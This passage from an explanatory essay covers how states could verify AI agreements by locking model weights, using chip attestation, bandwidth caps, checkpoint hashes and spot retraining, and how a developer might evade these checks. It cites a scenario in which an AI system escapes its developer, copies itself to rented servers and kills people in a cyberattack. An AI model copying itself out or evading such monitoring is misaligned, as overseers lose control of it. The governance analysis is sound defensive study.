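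These methods can restrain the developer only if a party independent of the developer takes part from the first training step. With changing blocks or multi-party computation, that party would run some of the machines throughout training. With homomorphic encryption, it could hold part of the key while the developer runs all the machines, but this is the slowest of the three methods.

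## International agreements that begin after a model exists

An independent party can take part from the first training step only if the developer has agreed to let it in by then. Governments may not reach such an agreement until a dangerous model already exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three possible futures to explain why states might want to check each other's AI projects, and in two of them the agreement comes after such a model exists. In one, an AI system escapes its developer's control, copies itself to rented servers and causes hundreds of deaths in a cyberattack, and the United States and China then limit new training runs. In the other, a US system can do almost all remote work, China threatens war, and the two governments agree that China may verify that US development is moving slowly.

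In both stories, the weights exist before any inspector arrives. In the first story, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments find and delete every copy of the escaped system, but they don't explain how anyone would know that no copies were left.

### Counting chips instead of copies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. In all six, a developer confidentially declares its large clusters and what it ran on them, and the other side checks that the declarations are accurate and complete.

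Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing time partly because stored data takes up so little space. A copy of a model kept in a safe therefore does not appear in the accounts until someone runs it. Scher and Thiergart also focus on use, arguing that a verifier must know about every running copy of a model to oversee it.

Whether counting chips exposes a hidden copy depends on how many chips the copy needs. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users. A trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form, however, fits on one server with eight GPUs. Scher and Thiergart think that governments might be able, with great difficulty, to control who runs a model that needs more than 64 leading chips, but probably could not if consumer hardware were enough. Counting chips could therefore stop a state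 from using a hidden copy to automate research on a large scale, but it probably could not stop an intelligence agency from running a few instances to plan a cyberattack.

Baker and colleagues think only two of their six methods, the chip features and the network taps, might show that a model remains contained, meaning that every copy is encrypted and readable only on approved chips. A small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and it involves too few people for whistleblowers or interviews to reveal it reliably. They count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a training run of that size would be hard to keep secret. But one person can copy a checkpoint, and if that person did so before the taps and chip features were in place, neither would reveal it.

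### Keeping the weights where they were trained

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to oversee every use of a model is to keep its weights in the data centre that trained them, or at a few monitored sites. Security there has to guard against the state that operates the site as well as outside thieves, so other states would have to help design it and keep checking it. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop. Monitoring can cover every checkpoint if it begins before training, but if it begins afterwards it confines only the copies still at those sites.

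Gloria Z (2026) favours physical limits for this kind of task in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post compares these limits to those of a robot that can lift only five kilograms and so is unlikely to injure anyone even if its safety training fails. Similarly, a network cable has a maximum data rate, so an inspector who has checked the cable knows the most data that could have passed through it, even if an intruder controlled all the software. Scher advised on the post, so its agreement with his report adds little independent support.

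Scher and Thiergart worked out such a limit for a different purpose, to stop small groups of chips from joining a large training run. Each group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only about 1 megabit per second to the outside. That is enough to carry a text model's questions and answers but far too little for gradients. Inspectors could check the equipment through visits and cameras without seeing any code.

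The same limit would be too loose to keep the weights in. The table shows what different connections allow for a trillion-parameter model:

| Outgoing connection | Most data it can carry in 100 days | Time to send a 4-bit copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 432,000 TB | 10 seconds |
| 1 Mb/s | 1.1 TB | 46 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 11 GB | Almost 13 years |

At 1 megabit per second, two complete 4-bit copies of the model could be sent out during a 100-day run. At 10 kilobits per second, only about 2% of one copy could. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a switch that restores full speed about once every 48 hours so operators can load new models. Ten seconds at full speed would be enough to send out a copy, so the switch should speed up incoming traffic only.

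The recommendation to set incoming and outgoing data rates separately suits training well. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 60 TB, and receiving them over 100 days would require about 56 Mb/s. The outgoing connection has to carry only progress figures and fault reports.

Limiting what one cable can carry does not help if there is a second cable or a hidden radio transmitter. Scher and Thiergart propose blocking radio signals with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure. They also want both sides to monitor what people carry in and out, and cite START, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. But START's inspectors were looking for missiles. A memory card that holds two 4-bit copies of the model's weights fits in a wallet, so guards would have to search people far more thoroughly.

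### Is the locked file the real model?

If a developer hands over a finished model to be locked, the other side also has to check that it is the right model, because the developer could submit a weaker version and keep the best one. Baker and colleagues separate this question from whether a model obeys the rules. They say that before testing a declared model, the verifier has to establish that the developer produced it as claimed.

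One method they propose is a certificate, signed by the chips, that records which code and data produced a model. The chips would have to run trusted system software from the moment they start, so that the developer could not delete a certificate or avoid creating one. The verifier would also have to identify the weights among all the numbers on a chip. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because a developer could disguise the weights.

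A model trained before the chips could issue such certificates will not have one. If the developer already sells access to the model, the verifier can still get some evidence by asking the public version and the submitted version the same questions. A large difference between their answers would suggest that the developer submitted a different model. This does not work for a model the developer has never released, which may be the one that worries the other side most.

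Special hardware for storing weights would leave the same question open. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth in importance among AI security priorities. The module would protect weights against theft or misuse. A strict design might accept weights only once and then only run the model, so nobody could later replace the weights or read them out. But the weights would have come from a training cluster somewhere else, and other copies might exist, as with a key imported into a hardware security module. The device could report a hash, or fingerprint, of its contents, which would be valuable if the other side already had the hash of a model whose training it had observed.

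### Three points at which a lock could begin

An agreement could apply the lock to a finished model, to a new model from its first training step, or to a later stage in the training of a model that already exists. Even if the lock works perfectly, the starting point determines what a dishonest developer could still have:

| Start of the lock | What the other side can establish | What the developer could still have |
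|---|---|---|
| A finished model | The locked copy runs only on approved hardware | A readable copy of the same model |
| The first step of a new run | The model came from the observed run, and any copying had to get past the monitored exits | Older models, or a model from a secret run |
| A later stage of training | The final version came from the observed stage | A copy of the model from before that stage |

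Locking finished models is the quickest option to arrange and would stop leaks by customers, but it gives the other state little reassurance about the developer. Observing a new training run from the start gives much more reassurance, but a large run takes months, and the older models stay unlocked in the meantime.

Locking a later stage looks like a sensible compromise, since developers often continue training a model they already have. Its value depends on how much of the training happens inside the lock. If the whole training takes *C* GPU-hours and a fraction *f* of them comes before the lock, someone with a copy from just before the lock needs

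(1 − *f*) · *C*

more GPU-hours to catch up. The 100-day run on 20,000 GPUs from the earlier cost example took 48 million GPU-hours and cost $144 million. If 95% of that computation came before the lock, the remaining 5% is 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $7.2 million at the same price. The owner of the copy could finish in five days on 20,000 GPUs.

A cheat might prefer to go slowly on fewer chips:

| Share of computation before the lock | GPU-hours needed to catch up | Cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
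|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 million | $144 million | 2,000 days |
| 50% | 24 million | $72 million | 1,000 days |
| 80% | 9.6 million | $29 million | 400 days |
| 95% | 2.4 million | $7.2 million | 100 days |
| 99% | 0.48 million | $1.4 million | 20 days |

If 95% of training is done before encryption begins, a developer can catch up with the encrypted model in 100 days using 1,000 GPUs. That is below the scale that Baker and colleagues aim to monitor, so the developer could probably do it without appearing in records of large-scale computing.

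The calculation assumes that whoever has the copy knows the data and methods of the locked stage. A thief may not know them, and might have to spend far more on experiments. The developer does, because its own engineers designed that stage, and it can skip the experiments that failed the first time. If it is allowed to query the locked model, it can also train the copy on the answers.

The copy may be useful without the last 5% of training computation. The amount of computation in a stage is a poor measure of what the stage adds. If the locked stage mainly teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer that wants to misuse the model would prefer to leave it out. If the stage teaches new skills in programming or research, the copy lacks them until someone repeats that training.

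The protection improves if the developer keeps training inside the lock. After another 45.6 million GPU-hours there, as many as in all the training before, catching up would take 1,000 GPUs more than five years, not counting the original 5%. A regime that locks a late stage today could therefore be useful a few model generations later, provided the developer never moves training back outside the lock.

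### What observation from the first step would require

Earlier sections described how an enclave can generate a model's starting weights and encrypt its checkpoints. To convince another state, the developer would also have to let that state check the process as it happens. The proposals suggest a procedure roughly like this:

1. Both sides audit the training program, build it independently and agree on its fingerprint. The machines then attest that they are running it. Gloria Z warns that the fingerprint has to cover every setting that affects the program's behaviour, because a single unrecorded setting could, for instance, turn off the encryption of checkpoints.
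2. The two sides choose the random starting weights together. Each picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. They then reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed for the random generator. Otherwise the developer could start from a model it had trained earlier and copied.
3. Whenever the program saves a checkpoint, the developer sends the other side its hash. This commits the developer to those weights without revealing them.
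4. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints at random. A cluster that both sides trust repeats the training in those intervals and compares the results.
5. Meters limit the outgoing network traffic, and guards from both sides control what people carry out.
6. When training ends, approved machines accept only weights that match the last hash.

The hash also needs a precise definition. For example, Gloria Z points out that if the hash doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, two very different models can have the same hash.

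Repeating part of the training can be cheap. On the K2 Team's schedule, the run would have about 2,030 intervals of 250 steps. Suppose the developer made false claims about 5% of them, perhaps because it used the chips for something else. A verifier that repeats 60 randomly chosen intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one false interval. Those 60 intervals take 3% of the computation, or $4.3 million for the $144 million run.

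In practice, GPUs may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the last digits. The trusted cluster therefore has to allow small differences between the weights and cannot just compare hashes. Baker and colleagues also say that a developer might fake convincing checkpoints for training that never happened, and that verifiers need further tests to catch this.

The cluster also needs the actual checkpoint from the start of each interval. If the verifier chose intervals only at the end, the developer would have to keep all 2,030 checkpoints. If it chose within a few hours of each save, the developer could delete most of them.

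This repetition cannot detect copying, because a stolen checkpoint has the same hash as the original. Evidence that no copy was made comes from the approved code, the enclaves and the monitored exits. If these are in place from the beginning, the two histories in the earlier example no longer look the same, because a copy would have had to pass a meter, a guard or an approved program.

Observers also have to account for the rest of the cluster, because an attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z notes that the operator could run something else in a second virtual machine on the same hardware. By her estimate, 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Power sensors might miss a diversion that small.

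If everything works, the other side knows that the final weights were produced from agreed random numbers through the declared steps, and how much data could have left through the monitored exits. The developer could still repeat the run in secret, since it has the code, the data and the seed, but it would need another 48 million GPU-hours. Hiding thousands of chips for several months is much harder than hiding a drive, and would be the easiest thing to detect from the accounts of computing time.

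### The developer's objections

A developer is unlikely to welcome foreign auditors. Scher and Thiergart expect that by the time states want such an agreement, code and weights may be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The verifier therefore needs ways to check the code and weights without taking them away.

Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster for this. The verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the developer controls the building and everything that leaves it. If the only output is "pass" or "fail", very little secret information can leak. An enclave could do the same with fewer people, if both sides trusted the chip. Scher and Thiergart also mention inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. Another option they mention is a form of escrow, in which the developer hands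 over an encrypted record of the run when negotiations start and reveals parts of it as they progress. Handing over the record at the start prevents the developer from changing its account later.

These arrangements protect the weights better than the code, because auditors have to read the training program to judge whether it can leak anything, and the program contains some of the developer's most valuable ideas. Gloria Z leaves open whether proprietary parts can stay private without making the audit unreliable. The auditors could concentrate on the small part that controls output, as suggested earlier for code reviews, but they would have to be sure the hidden parts could not bypass it.

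The chips also require trust in the companies that certify their secret keys. Gloria Z explains that those companies could, in principle, produce false attestations. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, so China would have to believe that the US government had not obtained a false attestation from them. Gloria Z thinks states would probably refuse to rely only on suppliers from one country, and hopes for chips whose designs anyone can inspect. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

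Separate devices such as network taps avoid some of these difficulties, because engineers can add them to existing clusters and both sides can inspect them. However, the taps can't check encrypted traffic without the keys. Confidential training encrypts the traffic between chips to keep the weights secret, so the developer would have to share the keys with the taps, and the weights could then leak from the taps too.

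Developers can also object that these measures would slow them down. The checks need not add much delay. The trusted cluster can repeat intervals while the main run continues, and Baker and colleagues think simple sensors could work without interfering with the chips. The objection is stronger against enclaves and code reviews, because enclaves lengthen every training step and a fault could leave the whole cluster idle until both sides approve a fix.

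Baker and colleagues respond to the worry about speed by arguing that developers and governments cut corners on safety because they fear that competitors will overtake them, and that a rule everyone can verify would reduce that fear. A delay that applies equally to both sides leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. This is a good answer for two states that have signed the agreement, but it would not reassure a developer whose closest competitor is in a country that has not signed.
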